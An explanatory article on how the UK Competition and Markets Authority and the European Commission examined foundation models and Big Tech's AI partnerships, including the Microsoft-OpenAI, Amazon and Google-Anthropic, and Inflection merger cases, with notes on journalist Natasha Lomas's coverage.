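# Natasha Lomas on Competition Regulators' Scrutiny of Foundation Models and AI Partnerships

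## Who is Natasha Lomas, and what did she report on AI and competition?

Natasha Lomas is a technology journalist who works in Europe. From 2012 to 2025 she reported for TechCrunch, an American news site about start-ups and the technology industry, where she covered, among other subjects, how competition regulators responded to the boom in generative AI. In May 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened a review of foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. It later examined deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology firms backed the younger companies that build these models. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

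### Career and outlook

Lomas covered business and consumer technology before she turned to policy. She studied English at Cambridge and journalism at Goldsmiths, University of London, according to The Org's *Natasha Lomas*, a profile on a site for company organisation charts. She then covered business technology for silicon.com and reviewed phones for CNET UK before TechCrunch hired her in 2012. She has also freelanced for the Guardian and the BBC. MWC Barcelona's *Natasha Lomas*, a speaker biography for the mobile-industry trade fair, lists her recent subjects as start-ups, technology policy and "the challenges of regulating platform power".

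Lomas's job at TechCrunch ended after Yahoo sold the site to Regent, a private equity firm, in March 2025. By June, TechCrunch had no editorial staff left in Europe. Waugh (2025), in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, listed Lomas among those leaving, along with Ingrid Lunden, who had led the site's international operation from London, and Romain Dillet, its senior reporter in Paris. In a LinkedIn post that Silicon Canals quoted, Dillet wrote that Regent did not think international start-up coverage was essential, and that he strongly disagreed.

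Lomas next became tech editor of Euractiv, a Brussels news site that covers EU politics. Waugh reported the appointment in June 2025, and Silicon Canals did so at about the same time. She probably still had the job in early 2026 but may have left by December 2026. Her undated MWC Barcelona biography lists it as her job, and because the fair takes place around the start of March, the biography must be for the 2026 fair at the earliest. Resilience Media, where Lunden is managing editor and Lomas is an editor-at-large, describes her as both a freelancer and Euractiv's current tech editor, managing a team of policy reporters. Her profile on The Org is headed "Tech Editor", but the text below lists the Euractiv job among her past positions.

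Lomas described her work most clearly in the statement she put out on leaving TechCrunch, before the Euractiv news. She wrote that she was looking for a new home for her "public interest reporting", and mentioned conversations with people working on AI, health technology, climate and fundamental rights. She said digital technology had spread more widely than ever, but "its impacts continue to be unevenly and even sharply felt", which was a large part of why the reporting mattered to her.

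A reporter who starts from there has an obvious reason to follow competition cases, which examine whether a few firms can set terms for everyone else. But Lomas did not mention competition, mergers or any particular company, and she was writing partly to attract editors who might hire her. Her statement does not imply a view on whether Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did harm, or on what the CMA should have done about it.

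### The reports that sources credit to her

This account relies on regulators' documents and on outlets that quote or credit Lomas, and the credits are few. The firmest dates from September 2023, when the CMA published the first report of its review, with seven proposed principles for the companies that make and use foundation models. Lomas (2023), in *UK’s competition watchdog drafts principles for ‘responsible’ generative AI*, covered those principles for TechCrunch. Continuing Ed Update, a blog on continuing education, reposted an excerpt under her name on 28 September. (That is the date of the repost. The article may be some days older.)

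ETCentric's *UK's Competition Office Issues Principles for Responsible AI* also quoted TechCrunch on the same announcement, without naming a reporter. The quoted material included TechCrunch's guess that the CMA might one day promote such a list as best practice. Lomas very probably wrote those words, since TechCrunch is unlikely to have run two separate stories on one set of principles, but this attribution depends on combining the blog with ETCentric.

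Two other TechCrunch stories are easy to mistake for Lomas's work. Lunden wrote the December 2023 story on the CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, and Dillet wrote the February 2024 story on Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French AI developer. Because at least three people on the European staff were covering these deals, the phrase "TechCrunch reported" doesn't show that Lomas wrote the story.

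That leaves one entry on the dated list, from September 2023. No Euractiv article on AI competition under her byline has turned up. This is weak evidence about her interests, since an editor who manages reporters does much of her work on articles published under their names.

### Foundation models and the firms that supply them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes two stages, pre-training on very large data sets and then fine-tuning for a specific use. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other material through the model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until it predicts that material well. Pre-training is the expensive stage. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained model and needs far less data and computing, so a bank or hospital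 that could never afford to build the original can afford to fine-tune it.

Fortune (2024), reporting on the CMA's review that April, defined foundation models more briefly as AI systems "that can be adapted to a range of tasks". This adaptability is why they concern competition regulators. A customer-service bot, a coding tool and a search engine may all run on the same model, and if only two or three companies can supply such models, every downstream business depends on those companies' prices and terms.

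Building a foundation model takes specialised chips, data centres, data, skilled staff and a lot of money. The CMA counted computing power, data and talent as critical inputs. Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships* named six firms with strong positions in the supply of these inputs: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

A start-up training a large model needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and it must pay for them before it has a product to sell. If it bought the chips, it would also need buildings, electricity and a fast network to connect them. Renting from a cloud provider is quicker, but few providers have capacity on that scale. The start-up must keep paying for computing after training, because the model uses more with every question it answers. Large firms have other things a start-up wants: data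 from search, video or shopping, the money to keep the fairly small number of people who have trained a large model before, and hundreds of millions of customers who already use their software.

An AI partnership is an arrangement in which a large technology firm gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution without buying the developer outright. The best-known is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and that its Azure service was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A developer that takes money from a cloud company may spend much of it on that company's cloud services.

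There is a decent case that these deals help competition, because without a rich backer many developers could not train a large model, and the incumbents would face fewer challengers. But the backer is often both a supplier to the developer and a rival selling its own AI products, and a developer that cannot leave its cloud provider may hesitate to compete hard with it. An exclusive contract also takes a big customer away from every other cloud company. Which of these effects is larger depends on the terms, which are mostly confidential. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents can find out more about them than a reporter usually can.

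### Market reviews, merger control and conduct rules

Regulators have used three kinds of tool on these markets, and a hypothetical deal shows how they differ. In it, Harbour, a large cloud company, invests £1 billion in Wren, a start-up that trains foundation models. Harbour gets 18% of the voting shares and one of nine board seats. Wren agrees to train and run its models only in Harbour's data centres for six years, and Harbour is allowed to sell those models to its own business customers. Wren's founders still run the company.

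In a **market review**, the regulator would start with the whole market rather than with Harbour and Wren. It would ask who has chips, how easily a developer can change cloud provider, and how many other start-ups have signed contracts like Wren's. One exclusive contract may be harmless, but if the five largest developers have each signed one with the same three cloud companies, a fourth cloud company may find nobody left to serve. A regulator would not notice this by reading Wren's contract alone.

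The CMA's review was of this sort. CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which launched the review, gave its aim as an early understanding of the market and of how the use of these models might evolve. The CMA then heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. Looking back in July 2026, the law firm Linklaters classes the review among the "soft" tools that authorities used first. A review like this cannot fine Harbour or cancel its contract, but it can help the regulator decide what to examine next. That is roughly what happened. By spring 2024, the CMA was considering merger reviews of several named deals, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models*.

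**Merger control** is the set of rules under which a regulator may review one firm gaining influence or control over another, and block it if necessary. Here the regulator does start with Harbour and Wren. It first decides whether Harbour has gained enough influence over Wren for the deal to count as a merger. If so, it assesses whether the deal is likely to reduce competition substantially.

UK law sets a low first threshold, material influence, which means that Harbour can materially affect Wren's commercial policy. The next level is de facto control, where Harbour in practice determines that policy without owning a majority, and the highest is outright legal control. The CMA normally presumes material influence when a holder has more than 25% of the votes, because such a holder can block certain shareholder resolutions. Harbour has 18%, so the CMA would have to look at the rest of the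 relationship, including whether the other directors defer to Harbour's and whether Wren could survive if Harbour switched off its chips. If Harbour later moved from material influence to de facto control, the CMA could treat that as a new merger and review it too.

The deal must also be large enough in the UK, by turnover or by share of supply. The CMA considers the second question only if the deal meets these tests. If the answer goes against Harbour, the CMA can make it sell the shares or give up the exclusivity. If there is no influence, the CMA cannot use merger control to address the six-year contract, however troubling it may be.

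The EU's test is stricter because its merger rules require control. In June 2024, ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that the Commission had dropped its merger review of Microsoft and OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft had not gained control. The same hypothetical stake could therefore count as a merger under UK rules but not under EU rules.

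Harbour might also hire Wren's founders and most of its engineers and pay to license its models, without buying Wren's shares. People in the industry call this an acqui-hire. Wren still exists legally, but much of what made it a competitor has moved to Harbour, and a merger regulator has to decide whether taking on the staff and their know-how counts as acquiring a business.

**Conduct rules** govern how powerful firms may behave, and the best known is the ban on abusing a dominant position. They apply whether or not Harbour has bought shares in Wren. Suppose that three years on, Harbour charges Wren's rivals double for the same chips, or builds Wren's assistant into its office software and makes other assistants awkward to install. A regulator could act on either. It would have to show that Harbour is dominant in some market and that the behaviour is an abuse, and Harbour would contest both.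 The six-year exclusivity could fall under a separate ban on anti-competitive agreements, which does not require dominance.

The Commission took this route with Microsoft's actual deal with OpenAI. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, ruled out a merger investigation of the two companies, and Fortune reported the same day that officials were about to question Microsoft's rivals about the exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud. The Commission has since opened abuse-of-dominance cases into how Meta and Google behave in markets for AI assistants. Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* describes these as separate investigations at a very early stage.

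The last two tools differ in timing as much as in their legal tests. Merger control applies early. In the UK, the CMA generally has four months after a completed deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, and it must judge mostly future effects. With Harbour and Wren, it would have to guess in the first year how a six-year contract will affect a market that may look quite different by the third. In a conduct case, the regulator can wait for evidence of what Harbour actually did, but by then Wren's rivals may have been paying double for some time.

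## What did the UK review of foundation models find?

In its 2023 review, the CMA found a fast-moving market with many competing developers and much that was still unknown. By April 2024 it was warning that a few large technology firms could come to control that market. The CMA did not set up the review to decide whether any company had broken the law, and it made no such finding.

### The launch in May 2023

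The review grew out of a government white paper (a statement of planned policy) on regulating AI. Ministers published it in March 2023 and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own areas: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. The CMA started its review on 4 May and gave interested parties until 2 June to respond.

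The CMA asked how the markets for foundation models and their uses might evolve, what opportunities and risks this would bring for competition and consumers, and which principles would best guide these markets from then on. The third question largely determined the review's output, a list of principles.

The CMA left out copyright, data protection, job losses and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) because it considered other authorities or the government better placed to deal with them. It also ruled out a detailed study of chip supply, although by April 2024 it was preparing a paper on AI chips.

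Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and Marcus Bokkerink, then its chair, recalled in their foreword the rush of new companies that came with the internet and smartphones, and warned that such periods can end with fewer companies holding market power. So the CMA was considering concentration from the start, even if it was not yet worried about any particular company.

### The initial report and its seven principles

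The CMA published its initial report on 18 September 2023. It covered competition among developers, the effect of foundation models on other markets such as search, and consumer protection. For each, the CMA described a range of outcomes from good to worrying, and what might move the market towards either. Linklaters, in *Carrot beats stick*, remarked that the CMA had written as much about what was unknown as about what was known.

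Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, listed five of these unknowns, including whether developers would need proprietary data and whether they would need ever larger models. If a start-up can train a good model on public web pages, Meta's store of social media posts gives Meta little advantage. But the CMA also thought developers might soon use up the public data, as Clifford Chance explained in *Competition and Markets Authority publishes report on AI Foundation Models* (2024). Meta's store could then be very valuable.

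In its seven principles, the CMA tried to describe the conditions for a good outcome. Harbour and Wren, the invented cloud company and start-up, can illustrate what a breach of each principle might look like.

Access means developers can keep getting the inputs they need without unnecessary restrictions. Harbour would breach it by refusing to rent spare chips to Wren's rivals because their models compete with Harbour's own assistant. Refusing because it had no chips left would not be a breach, though an outsider might have trouble telling the real reason.

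Diversity means a lasting mix of business models, including open and closed ones. Developers publish open models for others to run and adapt, while customers can use a closed model only on its owner's terms. Harbour would go against this principle if it invested in Wren on condition that Wren stopped publishing its models.

Choice means having enough ways to use a model. A business might build its own, fine-tune someone else's, buy a finished product, or connect its software to a developer's model through an API, which lets the software send requests and get answers back. If Harbour closed Wren's API and sold the models only inside its own office software, customers could no longer build something themselves with those models.

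Under the flexibility principle, a business that has chosen a model should still be able to switch to another or use several at once. A contract that charged a bank a penalty for trying a second model would breach this principle.

Fair dealing rules out anti-competitive conduct, including self-preferencing (favouring one's own products over rivals'), tying and bundling. Harbour would breach it by renting scarce chips only to customers who also bought its AI assistant. Competition law could already prohibit such conduct if Harbour were dominant, so this principle probably added the least to existing law.

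Transparency and accountability have more to do with protecting consumers. Transparency means telling businesses and consumers about a model's risks and limitations. Wren would breach this principle if it knew its model often invented refund rules and sold it to a travel agent without a warning. Accountability means that developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model into a product) are responsible for what the model tells people. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) expressed concern about businesses that denied responsibility for AI tools on their own websites, and cited press coverage of an airline held liable for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger.

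None of the seven principles was law. Clifford Chance noted that the CMA planned no further regulation for the time being, and a company that ignored the flexibility principle broke no rule unless its conduct also broke competition or consumer law. But the CMA wrote in its press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, that the principles would inform its approach to AI, including under new powers that Parliament was then considering.

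### Lomas's reading, and what the CMA confirmed

Lomas, who probably wrote the TechCrunch passages that ETCentric quoted, thought the list might become best practice "for avoiding competition complaints". She added that nothing was "set in stone yet", with an update due in early 2024, and that security and data protection were more obviously matters for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator.

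She was right that the list could change, although it changed little. The CMA confirmed six principles in April 2024, after merging flexibility into choice because both served the same purpose. Accountability was already on the September list, although the law firm Mills & Reeve described it as a replacement for flexibility. The choice principle now covered consumers as well as businesses. The CMA also added to the fair dealing principle that companies should not use partnerships or vertical integration to insulate themselves from competition. A vertically integrated firm works at several stages of the supply chain, for example by running data centres, training models and selling the finished product.

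"Best practice" was also a reasonable guess, though only partly right. In April the CMA urged firms to align their business practices with the principles, and it reported strong support for them among the companies and others it had consulted. This support should not count for much, since a company can easily endorse a principle that nobody can enforce. But the CMA did not promise that a company following the principles would avoid complaints, and such a company could still face a merger inquiry. A company that used the list only to avoid competition complaints would also have missed the half that concerned consumers.

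The CMA itself had left data protection out of the review, though in practice the subject overlaps with competition. Privacy rules on whether a developer may train on personal data copied from the web also affect who has enough data to compete. In 2024 the CMA noted that limits on such copying could favour companies that already hold proprietary data or can afford to buy it. It planned a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office on these overlaps.

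### What the CMA counted

The CMA published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report five days later. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments since 2019 involving the six big suppliers of AI inputs, including Google and Nvidia, which it abbreviated to GAMMAN. The CMA called these deals an "interconnected web".

The count covered a broad range of deals between a GAMMAN firm and a company that developed foundation models, used them in its products, supplied data for them or made tools for developers. Officials worked from public sources and did not try to find every deal. They counted anything that either company had publicly called a "partnership" or "collaboration" as a partnership. They counted an investment only if it was in cash, so credits for computing time did not qualify. Most of the deals did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more.

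Very different arrangements are therefore grouped together. Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic, and Microsoft had put $16 million into Mistral. Google had a deal for access to Reddit's data, and Meta had one with the picture library Shutterstock. Other deals only placed a developer's model in a cloud company's catalogue, where business customers could find it.

A total like this cannot show harm, because some of the deals in it probably help competition. For example, Mistral offered its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This adds three relationships to the total, but a developer with three distributors depends less on each than a developer with one. Readers also cannot tell whether 90 is a large share of AI companies' deals without knowing how many they made with everyone else. And because the count goes back to 2019, it cannot show by itself that anything got worse after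 the September report.

The count shows how widely the six firms were connected, and that several of them often backed the same company. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Inflection, for example, and Google and Nvidia both invested in Runway, which makes AI video tools.

The CMA proposed indicative factors for identifying worrying deals. It would be more concerned if one partner already had power over a critical input or in a market where companies might use the models, and if the models were highly capable. It would also look at whether one partner gained influence over how the other developed or sold its models, especially if the two exchanged information and had aligned incentives. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI plainly raises most of these questions, while listing a minor model in a catalogue raises few or none.

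### The three risks

The CMA grouped its concerns into three risks. One was that firms controlling critical inputs would restrict access to them. For example, a company that rents out chips and also runs a search engine might restrict access to its chips both to hold back a rival to its own foundation model and to stop someone else from using a model to build a better search engine.

There was fairly good evidence that inputs were scarce. Developers told the CMA they had trouble getting the latest chips, and press reports put the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the most widely used chip for this work, at up to a year. Only a few firms could rely on their own computing power. Skilled staff were scarce too, and OpenAI had reportedly offered Google researchers pay packages worth $10 million.

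But scarcity doesn't prove that firms are refusing to supply, and the CMA described this risk as something firms "may" do. Some of its evidence also suggested a lower risk. The CMA understood that no single source of data was essential. Intel, AMD and others were bringing out competing chips, and developers were making small models more capable. Microsoft, for instance, claimed that its Phi-2 model beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 roughly 26 times its size on certain tests.

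The next risk the CMA identified was that powerful firms could use their position in existing markets to steer customers' choices. Many people use foundation models through products they already have, such as a phone, a search engine or a word processor. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing, and Google was adding its own model to search. The owner of a product like these can preinstall its own assistant or make it work more smoothly than rival assistants. Customers may then never try a rival, even if it is better.

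The CMA thought this might be self-reinforcing. Exclusive use of a good model could strengthen a company's search engine, which would then collect more data for improving the model. One party it consulted doubted that this loop existed yet, because it could not retrain its models on users' feedback and would find doing so very expensive.

The CMA also found little evidence on switching. Most respondents had never switched models, which may mean that switching was hard or only that they had no reason to yet. One respondent compared the cost to that of changing other software and did not find it insurmountable.

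Partnerships were the third risk, and they could reinforce the other two. Suppose Wren needs Harbour's chips to train its models and Harbour's office software to reach customers. Harbour can then ask for a lot in return, perhaps exclusivity or a say in what Wren builds next. Wren might otherwise have become a serious competitor, but now Harbour profits from Wren's success and can influence its direction. The CMA was watching for incumbents using such deals to "quash competitive threats", even if those threats might never materialise.

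The regulator also suspected that some companies had designed their deals to stay outside the merger rules. Its main response was to step up its use of merger control, partly to learn which kinds of partnership the rules covered. It conceded that some arrangements might be harmful and still fall outside its powers.

### From curiosity to "real concerns"

Cardell presented the update in Washington on 11 April, at the American Bar Association's spring meeting on competition law. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, she said that "when we started this work, we were curious", but that now "we have real concerns".

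The contrast was slightly overstated, since Cardell had already spoken in September 2023 of a real risk that a few players would dominate AI. But the emphasis had certainly changed. The CMA set out good and bad outcomes that September, with many uncertainties between them. The following April, Cardell reported "a marked increase" in concern about where the market was heading and pointed to a specific group of firms.

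Part of Cardell's reasoning was that competition authorities could "almost certainly" have responded sooner to the rise of the big digital platforms over the previous 10 to 15 years. This is a reason to act early, but it is not evidence that AI markets will develop the same way.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, criticized the update on this point in a commentary that April, accusing the CMA of becoming "worryingly fatalistic" and of treating Big Tech's involvement as inherently problematic. Cato questioned why the CMA was more worried when its September report had counted about 160 foundation models and praised vibrant competition, and when, by the CMA's own account, more than 120 new models had come out since. Cato also objected to how often the CMA wrote of what large firms "could" or "may" do. It argued that the CMA should deal with anti-competitive acts when they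 arise, and that it would have made no sense to regulate MySpace in 2003 on the basis of Facebook's later dominance.

The CMA accepted that partnerships with large firms could bring developers scarce inputs and get their models to market faster, and that these partnerships "may be an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". It recognised that the largest firms had driven some of the innovation, and it wanted to preserve competition among them as well as from newcomers. It did not describe their involvement as a problem in itself, and Cardell told the Washington audience that the CMA must judge each deal on its own facts.

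Cato's argument about the evidence was stronger. The CMA had shown that large firms had the means to restrict competition and might have a motive, but not that any of them had done so. Yet the number of models is not enough to establish whether firms are restricting competition, for much the same reason that the number of partnerships is not. A hundred small models may put no competitive pressure on the two or three best ones, and many of the most capable open models came from very well-funded firms, including Meta. Cato and Cardell disagreed mainly about timing. Cato wanted the CMA to wait until harm appeared, while Cardell thought regulators had waited too long the last time.

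The CMA planned a further update for autumn 2024. But as of December 2025, the last entry in its timetable for the review was the technical report of 16 April 2024, and the CMA described its later work on AI markets as ongoing monitoring.

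## Why did the UK take no action against the AI partnerships it examined?

The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving AI developers, and it examined five of them under merger rules. It decided that it had no legal power to intervene in four, including Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and never decided whether those four harmed competition. The fifth was Microsoft's hiring of almost the whole team at Inflection, a chatbot developer. The CMA treated that as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

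### How the merger test works

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA asks whether a deal harms competition only if the deal first meets the tests for influence and size and is still within the four-month time limit. The Act's test for influence is whether two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct". An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) the CMA took the view that a team of staff and their know-how could count as one.

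When the CMA took up these cases, a deal could meet the size requirement in two ways, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Either the acquired business had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some kind of good or service in the UK and the deal added to that share. Suppose Harbour, the invented cloud company, ran chatbots with 30% of UK use, and Wren, the invented start-up, ran one with 1%. The deal would qualify even though Wren is small. If Wren had no chatbot, the deal would not qualify on that measure, and the CMA would have to find something else that both companies supplied.

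On 1 January 2025, the turnover threshold rose to £100 million and a third route opened for very large acquirers. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) calls this the hybrid test, which applies to acquirers with UK turnover above £350 million. The acquirer must also supply at least 33% of some good or service in the UK, but the target needs only a connection with the UK, and the two need not sell the same thing.

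The CMA needs little proof at the initial stage. It only has to believe that it "is or may be" the case that a merger has happened, and that there is a realistic prospect of harm to competition. All five AI cases ended at this stage.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. The CMA concluded in its closing decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since then, which Microsoft accepted during the inquiry. If the deal had been new, this finding would have settled the question of influence, but the four-month limit had expired years earlier.

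The CMA had twice decided not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, just after agreeing to invest another $10 billion, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided against an inquiry, because it thought Microsoft probably already had material influence over OpenAI and the new agreements did not change that. From then on, it could review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control, the power to determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

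The events of November 2023 suggested that it might have. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft learned of this less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab, and on 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft too unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft said publicly that it would take anyone who wanted to come. By the evening of 21 November Altman had his job back, and most of the board was to be replaced.

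The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December. If Microsoft could decide who ran OpenAI, it could perhaps also decide what OpenAI developed and sold.

After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Microsoft had very little direct contact with board members that week, and OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition. Microsoft had some say over the new board, but only through Altman, and the CMA did not find its role decisive.

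The CMA conceded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. This was a big concession, because Microsoft's readiness to hire all the staff made their threat to leave much more credible. Still, helping to reverse one decision in an emergency falls short of determining a company's commercial policy, so the CMA needed evidence from the rest of the relationship.

The CMA found that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had at times used this position to exert considerable influence. But Microsoft's formal rights were modest. It had few veto rights beyond those financial investors usually have, and it had no seat on the board. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. It gained the right to a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave that up in July 2024. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money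 in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks.

The evidence on computing looked worse for Microsoft. For years OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft, and the CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. On 21 January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could get any shortfall elsewhere. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres and other infrastructure.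 Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still use and sell it. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal. Microsoft also pointed to ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI had aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

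OpenAI's account of Microsoft's influence changed during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it made a further submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which it expected Microsoft to seek more influence, so it may have had its own reasons to stress Microsoft's power. The published decision omits most of the details as confidential.

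On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. It asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI "currently", and made no separate finding about the period before those changes. Microsoft might have had a harder case if the CMA had decided earlier, but so much of the published decision is redacted that outsiders cannot tell how close the case was.

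### Why the decision did not clear the deal

When it opened the inquiry, the CMA had several possible harms in mind. Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models from its rivals in cloud computing or office software. If OpenAI bought its computing only from Microsoft, other suppliers would lose an important customer in a new market. The two companies also competed in models and chatbots, and the partnership might weaken that competition.

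The CMA reached no conclusion on any of these because it had stopped at the question about influence. It wrote that its finding "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports that Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned on LinkedIn against reading the decision as a clean bill of health. The decision also covers the partnership only "in its current form", so the CMA could open a new case if Microsoft's control later increases.

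### The other four deals

The other cases all ended in 2024. Two concerned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The CMA gave its reasons in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| Deal | Main terms | Where the case ended | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | €15 million in bonds convertible into shares; Mistral to buy some computing from Microsoft and offer its models on Microsoft's cloud | Influence: Microsoft had no material influence | CMA, 17 May 2024 |
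| Microsoft–Inflection | Almost all the staff hired; non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology; larger credit line | Competition: no realistic prospect of substantial harm | CMA, 4 September 2024 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares; Amazon as main cloud provider; consultation rights | Size: UK turnover not above £70 million, and no 25% share | CMA, 27 September 2024 |
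| Google–Anthropic | Non-voting shares and convertible notes; non-exclusive computing and distribution deals; consultation rights | Influence: Google had no material influence | CMA, 19 November 2024 |

Mistral was the easiest case. The CMA cited Dillet's TechCrunch story, which put Mistral's valuation at about $2 billion. At that valuation, Microsoft's bonds would be worth less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat and no special veto, Mistral bought most of its computing from other suppliers, and Amazon and others also offered its models.

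The CMA's reasoning mattered more than the outcome. It explained that a contract to supply computing or distribute models could by itself give the supplier material influence over a developer, if it made the developer dependent on the supplier. Signs of dependence would include exclusivity or limits on how the developer could sell its technology. The law firm Weil observed that the CMA had been testing the limits of material influence for several years in cases about minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases let it consider contracts.

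Google's deal with Anthropic raised the same issue and involved much more money. A side letter first signed in October 2022 gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of this right only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Google's shares also carried no votes. Anthropic bought computing from both Amazon and Google, apparently to avoid depending on one supplier. The internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

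Although Amazon had similar consultation rights and was Anthropic's main cloud provider, the CMA did not decide whether it had influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was too low, and the CMA could not find a 25% share after trying various ways to describe and measure what the two companies supplied. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, had argued this in its submission that May. CCIA (2024) saw an overlap only in developing foundation models, where it wrote that the CMA had itself identified over 300 competitors.

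The CMA reached the question about competition only in the Inflection case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a licence to its technology. The CMA found that the team, together with the licence and other assets, let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI products inside its own business. A company therefore cannot avoid UK merger control just by hiring another company's staff instead of buying its shares.

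Microsoft's deal with Inflection was big enough for the CMA to review because their combined share of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 was above 25%, with Inflection adding between 0% and 5%. The share was that high because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, given Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI, although the CMA was too late to review that influence itself.

The CMA then looked at what customers would lose. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to increase or keep its users. Competitors did not see its selling point, emotional intelligence, as much of a threat, and they could copy the features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and no potential customer who had looked at its models identified a feature that made them more attractive than those of established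 rivals. This is fairly good evidence that the deal did little harm, but it is of little use in judging the partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, which had some of the best models available.

### Complaints from both sides

Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns and litigates against large technology companies, thought the CMA had given way on OpenAI. Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, told the BBC that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator" (TechRadar, *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*). Microsoft replied that the partnership and its continued evolution promoted competition and innovation.

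The suspicion had some basis. Ministers were pressing regulators to put economic growth first, and in January 2025 they had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The decision also came one day after the inquiry's formal launch on 4 March, the date given in Ticker's (2025) copy of the CMA's notice.

The timing is weaker evidence of pressure than it looks, however. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that it was asking for comments in December 2023, before any formal investigation, and it worked on the case over the next 15 months. The CMA had also closed three other cases for lack of jurisdiction in 2024. This is consistent with the CMA applying the same test throughout, though it doesn't rule out pressure on a decision that required so much judgement.

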